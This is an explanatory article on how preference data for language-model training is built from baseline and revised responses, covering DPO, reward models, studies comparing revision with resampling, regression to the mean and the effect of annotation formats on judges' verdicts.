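# Judging whether a revised model response is better than the original, and how far to trust the human curator who decides

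## Baselines, revisions, judges and curators

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, then on much smaller sets of examples that show the behaviour they want. One way to make such an example is to revise a response the model has produced and keep the revision if a person judges it better than the original. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, bases the use of such judgments on the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

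A *prompt* is the text that a user sends to the model, and the *baseline response* is the model's original answer. A person or a model then edits that answer to try to improve it, producing the *revised response*. A *judge* reads both and says which is better. The judge can be a paid worker, a user, a researcher or another language model. An *annotator* is a person whom a developer recruits to judge or edit responses under written instructions. The *curator* is the person who decides which examples enter the training data, and in a small project often does the judging too.

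Here is an invented case, short enough to print whole. The user's prompt is:

> Write an email of no more than 40 words asking my landlord to return my deposit. I moved out on 1 March.

The baseline response:

> Hello, I moved out on 1 March. I know deposits can take time to return, but could you let me know when I might expect mine? Thank you so much!

The revised response:

> Hello, I moved out on 1 March and have not yet received my deposit. Please return it in full by the end of this month, or tell me in writing what you are deducting and why. Thank you.

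If the curator prefers the revised email, the project stores the prompt, the revised response labeled "chosen", and the baseline response labeled "rejected". Such records are called *preference data*. Zhao describes this three-part format as a de facto standard in a university lecture, *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (2026). Lambert points out that "chosen" marks only the better of the responses shown, and both may be wrong.

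The record also doesn't include the curator's reason for preferring the revised email. The baseline email has 48 words, which is over the limit, and the revised one has 38. But the revision also drops the pleasantries, sets a deadline that the user never mentioned and asks for a written account of any deductions. The curator may have chosen it because it meets the word limit, or just because they like firm emails.

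### Two ways to train on the result

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. In its plainest form it uses the prompt and the revised response and ignores the baseline. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y'$ for its revised response and $\pi(y' \mid x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to that response. Fine-tuning on $n$ examples adjusts the model to maximise

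$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i).$$

So the model imitates everything in the chosen text. In the deposit email, that includes the deadline and the closing "Thank you" as much as the length.

Preference training uses both texts and learns from the difference. A widely used version, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the quantity to minimise for each pair is

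$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the two terms. The quantity shrinks when the chosen text gains more probability relative to the frozen copy than the rejected text does. Both emails open with "Hello, I", which cancels out exactly, so the training signal comes from where the texts begin to differ.

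This formula depends only on the gap between the two texts. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that training can widen the gap in three ways: it can make the chosen text more likely and the rejected one less likely, make both more likely but the chosen one by more, or make both less likely but the rejected one by more. In the third case, the model becomes less likely to write the text the judge preferred. To guard against this, Meta's researchers added a small fine-tuning term on the chosen responses to their DPO training (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

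Training a model to imitate an edited response is not always better than training it on the contrast between the draft and the edit, or vice versa. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study records of users editing a model's responses for their own purposes. People often fix the worst of a draft and leave the rest, so the edited text can still be far from the best possible answer, and a model that imitates it will have the same shortcomings. The contrast between draft and edit still shows the model how to improve. Misra and colleagues also use the size of the edit as a third signal, which the model should learn to reduce. They prove that the strengths of the three approaches depend on the user, the data and the model. In tests with simulated users, a combination did better than any one of them alone.

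### What a reward model does

People can read only so many pairs. A *reward model* extends their verdicts to responses they have never seen: it is a model that developers train on preference data to score responses as the judges would. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of two responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ to the same prompt, then the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is the logistic function of the difference:

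$$\sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores have meaning, so a high score does not show that a response is good.

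Developers then use the scores in training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used them as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and is adjusted to favour those that score well. For Llama 3, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, used the reward model to select the best, and fine-tuned on the selected responses. A modest number of human judgments can therefore guide the selection of a very large number of texts.

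Zhao stresses that a reward model learns to predict what the raters preferred, including their biases, so if they systematically favoured longer answers, the model will score longer answers higher. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists the factors combined in that single score, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotator's culture and even the interface they used.

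### Where the practice comes from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces its method, training on human comparisons, to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, which others then extended to summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, and the ranking alone covered some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported more than a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. As its models improved, annotators found more and more of the pairs too close to call.

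In most of those comparisons, a model wrote both responses from scratch. Revisions became a second source of data in 2022. That April, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 model-written summaries of Reddit posts and had the model rewrite each summary 20 times using the comment. They used software to select the rewrite closest in content to each comment, then fine-tuned on the selected rewrites.

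In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (December 2022) also removed the human comment. Their model answered a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised and rewrote its answer following instructions based on one of 16 written principles. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, with a principle drawn at random for each round. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the rewrites from every round.

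Their preference data came from a separate, later step, in which a model compared two new responses from the fine-tuned model. Summaries of the work sometimes merge the two steps, as Zhao's lecture does by treating the original response as "rejected" and the revision as "chosen". D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did build their pairs that way in 2024. For each of 32,000 prompts, they took a small Llama 3 model's response, had the stronger GPT-4-turbo revise it minimally, and labeled the original the loser and the revision the winner without having a judge compare them.

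Human editing developed similarly. For Llama 3, annotators picked the better of two responses and, for some prompts, then improved it, either by hand or by prompting the model with feedback. This produced a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had some annotators write feedback and others edit.

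Several of these projects treated the revision as better because a person or model had tried to improve the original. That's often a reasonable assumption, but a revision can introduce an error or spoil a good sentence. Asking a judge to compare each pair can catch those cases.

### Three questions in one verdict

A curator's verdict shows only that the curator preferred the revision. People easily infer from it that the revision is better, that other judges would agree, and that training a model on the revision will improve the model, but any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

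Whether the revision is better depends on which quality one compares. Anyone can count the words in the deposit email, but deciding how firm it should be takes judgment. Bai and colleagues scored successive revisions with reward models trained on human verdicts. Harmlessness scores rose with each round and helpfulness scores fell, so the same rewrites were better or worse depending on the scale. The researchers warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print a sample revision with both a factual correction and a stylistic change. It corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, and it adds a flourish about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which some readers will like and others will want to cut.

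The curator's own verdict is no evidence that other people would agree with it. A tenant who needs a reference from the landlord might well prefer the softer email, even with its eight unnecessary words. Ouyang and colleagues checked their results with labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. That is reassuring about large differences. The full-size InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons, and a baseline response and its light revision will usually be much closer in quality.

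What a model learns from the pair depends on the model as well as on the texts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the chosen responses are worth 8 out of 10, the rejected ones are worth 6, and the model already writes at the level of 9. Even if every judge correctly prefers the chosen responses, training that makes them more likely can make the model worse.

The experiment by Scheurer and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two levels. Human evaluators preferred the selected rewrites to the initial summaries 67% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned one model on the rewrites and another on the initial summaries, and had evaluators compare the two models' summaries of 100 new posts. The model trained on rewrites won 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The clear advantage in the texts had shrunk to one that could be due to chance with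 so few posts. This is one small study from 2022 that fine-tuned GPT-3, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other cases. Some drop is unsurprising, though, because a model has to work out from the examples what made the chosen text better, and one deposit email fits "keep to the word limit" as well as it fits "always set a deadline".

### An invented project

In a hypothetical example, a small team wants to improve a model and has collected 200 prompts, including the request for the deposit email. Each prompt has one baseline response, from the model the team plans to train, and one revised response. A single curator reads all 200 pairs and gives a verdict on each, and no second reader checks the verdicts. When the curator prefers the revision, the team adds it to the fine-tuning set and also saves both responses and the verdict as preference data.

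## What a revision should be compared with

If the curator in the invented project prefers most of the revised responses, the cause may be something other than the revising. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a second attempt will sometimes beat the first by luck. The reviser may simply be a stronger writer than the model, as when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo revise the responses of a small Llama 3 model. Somebody may also have picked the revision from several drafts, as Scheurer and colleagues did when they kept one rewrite out of 20. In each case, the team might have got an equally good response without showing anyone the baseline.

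To learn whether starting from the baseline helped, the team has to compare the revised response with what the same writer would have written from the prompt alone.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, ran this comparison on pairs of language models. One model, the generator, drafts an answer, and the other, the reviewer, revises it. They measured accuracy, the share of correct answers, under four conditions:

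- $x_1$, the baseline: the generator answers the question.
- $x_2$, the revision: the reviewer gets the question and the generator's draft, with instructions to find errors and give its own best answer.
- $x_3$, the fresh answer: the reviewer gets only the question, in the same prompt that the generator had.
- $x_4$, the empty draft: the reviewer gets the same instructions as for the revision, but with a placeholder where the draft would be.

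For multiple-choice questions, the placeholder has the form of a real answer, with two reasons and a letter, but the reasons are stock phrases about no question in particular and the letter is arbitrary. The total gain from revision then splits into three parts:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{re-solving}}.$$

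This always holds because $x_3$ and $x_4$ cancel. The content effect is the value of what the generator wrote, since nothing else differs between the two conditions. The scaffold effect is the value of being asked to review something shaped like an answer. The re-solving effect is how much better the reviewer is than the generator at answering from scratch.

One of the tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and scored 33.3%. After the stronger Gemini Flash revised them, the score was 87.4%, which looks like a triumph for revision. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered afresh, and 90.4% when it reviewed an empty draft. In numbers of correct answers, the four conditions gave 66, 173, 178 and 179, so the gain of 107 splits as

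$$107 = -6 + 1 + 112.$$

Re-solving accounts for slightly more than the whole gain. Gemini Flash got six fewer answers right on balance with the real drafts, a difference small enough to be chance.

The results for Ning and colleagues' other pair of models are slightly more favorable to revision. GPT-5-mini scored 79.3% on GPQA when it revised drafts by Gemini Flash Lite, and 76.3% when it answered afresh. That difference could also be chance, but a real benefit of a few points is easy to miss with only 198 questions.

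### Code, and a weaker reviewer

The results on code show why the empty draft matters. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,054 programming problems, GPT-4o-mini's drafts scored 28.5%. Gemini Flash scored 78.1% when it revised those drafts, 43.1% when it answered from scratch, and 86.0% when it reviewed an empty stub of a program. The scaffold therefore added 42.9 points, and the content of the real drafts lowered the score by 7.9 points. Without the stub result, the 35-point gap between revisions and fresh answers would look like a benefit of the weak drafts.

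Ning and colleagues suggest that a stub leads the model to finish a runnable program, including the routine parts that read input and print output. A weak draft has those parts too, but the reviewer tends to keep its poor choices. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stub from the effect of the changed instructions. For the other pair of models, the harm from real drafts grew with difficulty, from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones.

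The researchers also swapped the roles, so the stronger model wrote the drafts and the weaker one revised them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash in both arrangements.

| Task and writer of the draft | Baseline | Revision | Reviewer's fresh answer | Review of an empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, weaker model | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Code, weaker model | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 |
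| GPQA, stronger model | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 |
| Code, stronger model | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 26.5 |

GPT-4o-mini did much better with good drafts than it did alone, with a content effect of 26.8 points on GPQA and 25.1 on code. On GPQA, though, its revisions were still 32 points worse than the drafts it started from. On code, its revisions were better than both the drafts and its own fresh answers, which is what one would hope for from revision.

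Unlike these tests, the deposit email from the invented project has no answer key, but the team can still borrow their design. Whoever revised the email can answer some other prompts without seeing the baselines, and the curator can compare those fresh responses with the baselines too. If the fresh responses win as often as the revisions do, the baselines contributed little to the revisions' quality. Revising may still be worthwhile for preference training, because a light edit differs from the baseline in fewer ways than a new text does.

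### Revising compared with trying again

When a model revises its own response, no stronger writer is involved, so the natural comparison is with more attempts by the same model. Early research often left this comparison out. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. Some experiments had used the right answer to guide the correction, but that answer isn't available in practice. Others had started from needlessly weak responses, for instance by letting the model search the web only when correcting its answer. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or after fine-tuning on a large amount of data.

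*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared revising a response with choosing from the same number of samples. For revision, a judge model criticised a response and the generator revised it, up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version. For reranking, the generator wrote ten separate responses and the judge picked one. The researchers also scored the single response the generator gives when it always takes the most probable next word. They divided the revision score by each of the other two scores and kept the lower ratio, so a value above 1 would mean that revision beat both alternatives.

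All six judge models that could write critiques averaged below 1, from 0.941 to 0.996. Keeping the lower of two ratios pulls the average down somewhat, but the separate results also show that revision did not clearly beat both alternatives on any dataset. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions and found that the critiques focused on style. They included praise for wrong answers that were easy to follow, and minor complaints about correct answers that led the generator to change them, sometimes to wrong ones. The judge models dated from 2024 and had at most 70 billion parameters, so revision might work better with stronger critics.

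Ten responses don't take the same amount of computation as one response with nine rounds of criticism, because the model has to write the criticism too. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) therefore counts every token, the unit of text that a model generates. It compares seven methods with repeated sampling, which asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer, using the same number of tokens. None of the methods was reliably better than sampling in any of 36 comparisons, and in all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, the method scored lower. At 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the two methods that made a model rewrite its answers were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind sampling.

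Mirzaei also tested a method in which the model retries only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged its answer correct on every question, so it never retried. This is an extreme case of models' frequent bias towards their own text. The study covers only small models and mathematics, where one can take a majority vote by counting matching answers. Majority voting doesn't work for tasks such as writing an email to a landlord, because the drafts will all differ.

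By contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a structured form of refinement improved on resampling after accounting for compute, especially in smaller models. However, its final answer comes from a vote among several refined solutions, so the method combines revising with sampling. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) also treats revising and sampling as competing uses of a fixed budget.

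Later work supports what Kamoi and colleagues found about both prompting and fine-tuning. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, tested a range of existing models and found that they showed no clear ability to improve their own responses and sometimes made them worse. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the preferred response in a pair when given the rejected one. After this training, the model's average score rose with successive revisions, while the average score of separate samples stayed flat. However, one would expect the average to stay flat under repeated sampling, and the best of those samples would have been a more demanding comparison.

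Wang and colleagues compared revision with the harder rival, which is to generate several responses and choose the best. They used the human feedback and edits in HelpSteer3 to train one model to write feedback and another to edit, then tested them on Arena Hard, an automatically scored set of difficult requests. A reward model's choice from 16 unedited responses scored 88.5. When the system edited all 16 before the reward model chose, the score was 90.2, but this took extra computation. A version with eight initial responses and more feedback on each one scored 91.0 while generating about as much text as the 16 unedited responses. So revision can beat resampling with similar computation, at least with models trained for the purpose. The feedback seems to matter, since a model trained to edit without it scored 84.5, no better than the 85.0 of a single unedited response.

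### Errors fixed and correct answers broken

A net gain doesn't show how many good responses the reviser made worse. In the GPQA case, Gemini Flash corrected 110 of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and made 3 of its right ones wrong, which gives the net gain of 107. Ning and colleagues also took 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set. There GPT-5-mini revised Gemini Flash Lite's answers and raised the number correct from 57 to 91. It corrected 71 wrong answers but made 37 right ones wrong, nearly two-thirds of those that had been right. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, since Gemini Flash Lite got only 12.6% of the questions right, and a reviewer has no particular reason to preserve a lucky guess.

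Whether revision pays depends on how good the baselines already are. Let $a$ be the share of baselines that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong ones that the reviser fixes, and $b$ the share of correct ones that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)f - ab.$$

If a reviser fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of correct ones, its net effect depends on how many of the original answers were correct. If 50 of 100 were correct, it fixes 20 and breaks 5, for a gain of 15. If 90 were correct, it fixes 4 and breaks 9, for a loss of 5. The reviser is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second it has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to break. As models improve, a reviser that changes every answer will eventually do more harm than good.

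Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, observed this with open-ended responses. They trained a reviser on pairs of worse and better responses and found that it revised responses indiscriminately. Their test data had seven responses per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. According to a group of reward models, the reviser improved 88.6% of the lowest-ranked responses that it changed, but only 32.7% of the top-ranked ones.

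Chen and colleagues then trained a second version that first classifies a response as needing a major revision, a minor one or none. Of the top-ranked responses that this version changed, 55.7% improved. Its output for top-ranked responses was better than the original in 14% of cases, worse in 10% and tied in the rest. But it also left some poor responses unchanged. An early version of Wang and colleagues' editing model had a similar problem, returning about 30% of responses unchanged even when the feedback identified clear faults.

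In HelpSteer3's human check, annotators compared the output of the full feedback-and-editing system with a single unedited response on 44 prompts. They rated the system's output better 16 times, worse 7 times and about the same 21 times. Because the system also chose among several drafts, the 16 wins can't all be credited to editing.

In the invented project, the curator is supposed to catch the broken responses, because only revisions that the curator prefers enter the fine-tuning set. The project can therefore tolerate a reviser that often damages responses, as long as the curator notices. The curator can easily see a dropped pleasantry in the deposit email, but may miss a wrong date in a long answer.

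### Baselines chosen because they scored badly

A team with little time may revise only the baselines that scored worst. Those responses would tend to score higher on a second judging even if nobody changed them, because a score depends partly on accidents of judging, such as a misread sentence or a judge in a bad mood. The lowest scores tend to go to responses that were both poor and unlucky, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

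Its size depends on how noisy the scores are. Let $\mu$ be the average score of all baselines, $s_1$ the first score of a particular baseline and $s_2$ its score when someone judges the same text again. If quality and noise are independent and both roughly bell-shaped, the expected second score is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_2 \mid s_1] = \mu + r(s_1 - \mu),$$

where $r$ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality. If half the variance is noise, $r$ is 0.5. Baselines that the team picked for scoring 2 points below average will then score about 1 point below average on rejudging. They seem to have improved by a point with no revision at all. If the team does revise them and the edits are really worth half a point, a comparison with the old scores will show a gain of 1.5 points, three times the true effect.

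The remedy is to judge the baseline again along with the revision, as happens anyway in a side-by-side comparison. Using more than one rating to pick the baselines also helps. Averaging three independent ratings, each as noisy as before, raises $r$ to 0.75, so baselines picked because their average rating was 2 points below the mean will score about 1.5 points below it when judged again.

Luck also affects the writing itself. A model that usually writes decent emails will sometimes write a bad one, and its next attempt will probably be better whether or not anyone revises the first. Comparing the revision with a fresh response from the model corrects for this, but judging the bad email again doesn't.

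The same thing happens in reverse with unusually good responses. When Chen and colleagues plotted the scores of revised responses against those of the originals, the trend line was

$$\text{revised score} = 0.32 \times \text{initial score} + 2.37.$$

On average, a response that scored −2 before revision scored about 1.7 afterward, and one that scored 6 dropped to about 4.3. Part of this pattern would probably appear even if the reviser had ignored the originals and written new responses, because some of the best originals were lucky attempts and a new attempt is unlikely to be as lucky. Revision did make those responses worse, but the slope of the line alone doesn't show that the reviser is especially prone to spoiling good writing.

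The same effect can occur with the revisions that a curator keeps. If the team scores its revisions and keeps the highest-scoring ones, some will have been kept because they were rated generously, and their scores will fall when somebody else rates them.

### How people edit under instructions

Human editors who are free to change anything will change things to suit their own taste. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues separated finding faults from fixing them. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each response, in 2 to 10 sentences that began with an overall helpfulness rating. The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback whose ratings agreed most, because they had found that outlying ratings tended to be mistakes. A different group of annotators then edited the response to address that feedback and summarized their changes.

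Wang and colleagues left out responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful at all, since the former had nothing to improve and the latter needed a complete rewrite. This avoids needless changes to good responses and excludes most revisions that would answer the prompt again from scratch. However, the edits therefore provide little evidence of how revision would work on a model's best and worst responses.

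Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues classed these as bad edits and had the work redone, then trained a reward model to prefer the good edits to the bad ones. They called an edit bad if it didn't follow the feedback, so an edit that ignored a foolish comment and improved the response would also be labeled bad.

Bad edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while good edits to the same responses lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors left to themselves preferred deleting to writing because deleting is less work.

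In the main set of 14,461 edited responses, edits added 170 characters on average, and nearly all of the increase came from coding tasks. Coding responses averaged 2,244 characters before editing, and edits added an average of 782, or about 35%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to added comments and explanations, and to code for cases the original had missed, such as making a program run on Windows as well as Unix. Edits to general responses added 34 characters on average, while edits to science and engineering responses removed 28 and edits to responses in languages other than English removed 91.

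A judge who prefers the longer code may value the extra cases it handles, or may just be impressed by the amount of explanation. Running both versions on the cases the original missed would help to show which. Comparing the revision with a fresh answer of about the same length would also help, by showing whether the edit improved the response more than an extra 782 characters could have anyway.

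## How two responses are put before a judge

A team comparing two responses has to decide what to ask the judge, because the same judge may favour different responses depending on how the team asks the question. The table shows what a judge who mildly prefers the revised deposit email might enter in each of five common formats.

| Format | Possible entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
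| Forced choice | Revised | Whether the judge had any real preference, how strong it was, and why |
| Choice with ties | Revised | Strength and reason |
| Graded preference | Revised slightly better | The reason, and whether either email is any good |
| Separate scores from 1 to 7 | Baseline 5, revised 6 | The reason, and any difference too small to change a score |
| Rubric, item by item | Within 40 words: baseline no, revised yes. Suitable tone: baseline yes, revised partly | How much each item matters, and anything the rubric omits |

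Annotators who must choose between two responses have to record a preference even when they have none. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of answers and marked 39 as equally good. In the other 57 pairs, they agreed with a judge model's ranking 41 times, or 72%. If they had been forced to choose and had picked at random for the 39 ties, the expected agreement would have dropped to 63%, making the judge model look less accurate than it was.

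An ordinary tie doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), three senior scholars compared models' answers to questions bearing on Islamic ethics, and could choose either answer, "Tie" if both were good, or "Both Fail" if both were inadequate. When they compared a baseline model with one fine-tuned on curated responses, 19.8% of their verdicts were "Tie" and 14.4% were "Both Fail".

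A graded preference also shows which verdicts are weak. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them judged some pairs again three days later. These ten preferred the same response for 73.9% of the pairs they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With only 75 repeated comparisons, the gap could be partly chance, but it led the researchers to test their models only on the "much better" pairs.

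### When scores and choices disagree

Suppose a judge scores the two deposit emails on separate days, from 1 to 7. The baseline email is friendly and reads naturally, so it gets a 6. The revised email gets a 5 because the judge dislikes the deadline. Later the judge sees the two side by side. The revised email includes the line "Please return it in full", which makes it obvious that the baseline email only asks when the deposit might arrive and never asks for its return, even though that was the whole request. The judge now picks the revised email.

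The judge was sincere both times. They scored each email against their own idea of a good one, but to choose between the emails they compared them with each other, and noticed a difference they had missed.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often the two formats disagree, using Alpaca-7B's responses to general instructions. Alpaca-7B is a small early chat model. Human annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, chose the better of two responses or marked them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into choices, with the higher-scoring response as the winner and equal scores as a tie. Across 500 pairs, the converted scores matched the direct choices only 40.6% of the time. When GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, they matched 42% of the time.

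In most of the human mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of all pairs, while the two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%. But those reversals make up about a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner. Some of them would have occurred without a change of format, because people disagree with one another. One annotator's direct choices agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even though Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when just one side said "equal".

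The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses to new instructions. People compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When they chose between responses directly, selection by the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points, and selection by the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they scored the responses instead, the gains were about 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one.

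Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course worked on 720 dialogues with two possible replies each, and two people judged every item. They scored replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, in a separate session, said which reply they preferred and by how much. A person's scores and direct choices matched in 60% of cases and favored opposite replies in 12%. Some of those people may have changed their minds between sessions, as they might have if they had used one format twice.

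Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the format made little difference to how often annotators agreed with each other. Two people gave the same verdict on 54% of pairs when it was derived from their scores, and on 59% when they chose directly. After correcting for chance agreement, the values were 0.38 and 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The format did change which dialogues annotators disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other, so a pair that looks hard to judge may be hard only in that format.

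*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese paintings, provides better evidence for direct choices. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 50 paintings of their type on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared pairs, choosing one painting or a tie. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and correlated it with the group's ranking, where a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for direct choices and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores.

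That comparison favors direct choices, because each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but received only one score per aspect from each expert. Zhao and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by converting the scores into choices on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose directly and on 28.7% when the choices came from their scores. Direct choices still had an advantage, but part of it may have come from the experts' familiarity with the paintings, since they always did the scoring first.

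The experts also used the scale very differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for the score levels. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Direct choices left less room for such habits but didn't remove them. Some experts never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

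These were aesthetic judgments, and direct choice had the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception and the smallest for coloration. The advantage may be smaller still for responses that judges can check against facts. The two studies also prepared their judges differently. Zhao and colleagues gave experts a written description of each score level, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined.

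In the invented project, a direct choice is the natural format, because the team wants to know whether the revision is better than the baseline. It also takes little time, since with two responses per prompt, one comparison replaces two scores. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 108 hours comparing pairs and 7 hours scoring, but only because they compared each painting with so many others. Differences in how people use a scale matter less while one curator does all the judging, since a harsh curator is harsh to both responses, but they would matter once a second judge joined. Scores remain useful for deciding whether the winner is good enough to train on, though a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would do for that.

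### One verdict or several

A revision is often better on one criterion and worse on another. Suppose a user asks how many days February has. The baseline response is "28." The revised response is "28 in most years and 29 in leap years, which come every four years, except in century years that are not divisible by 400." The revision is more accurate but much longer than many users would want.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe a simple way to score such responses item by item. A judge model marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0. If $v_i$ is the mark on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the rubric score is

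$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Two judges can give both responses the same scores on every criterion and still choose different winners, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose the baseline response gets 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and the revised one gets 1 and 0. With equal weights, the baseline wins 0.75 to 0.5. If accuracy counts three times as much as brevity, the revision wins 0.75 to 0.625. The revision wins only when accuracy has more than twice the weight of brevity.

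*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people agreed more about single attributes than about which response was better overall. Seven raters judged 21 pairs of responses. On average, two raters chose the same overall winner 57.6% of the time, but agreed 92.8% of the time when comparing the responses on a single attribute. Overall agreement was low partly because the researchers had picked pairs on which judge models disagreed. In one case, 19 judge models split 8 to 11 over which of two responses about home workouts was better. All 19 rated one response more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the other more insightful.

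Separate criteria don't settle every dispute. When two judge models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Weighting the criteria differently can't resolve a disagreement about accuracy, so somebody has to check the facts.

A single overall verdict doesn't show how the judge weighed one quality against another. In *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators compared each of about 3,200 pairs of translations into Chinese for faithfulness to the source, fluency, consistency of style and overall quality. They could call a pair equal on any of these, but did so least often for overall quality. The researchers suggest that the overall verdict draws on several aspects, so a difference in any of them can decide it. In their illustrative pair, one translation is closer to the formal style of the source and the other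 reads more fluently, but a verdict of "A is better" would leave out that difference.

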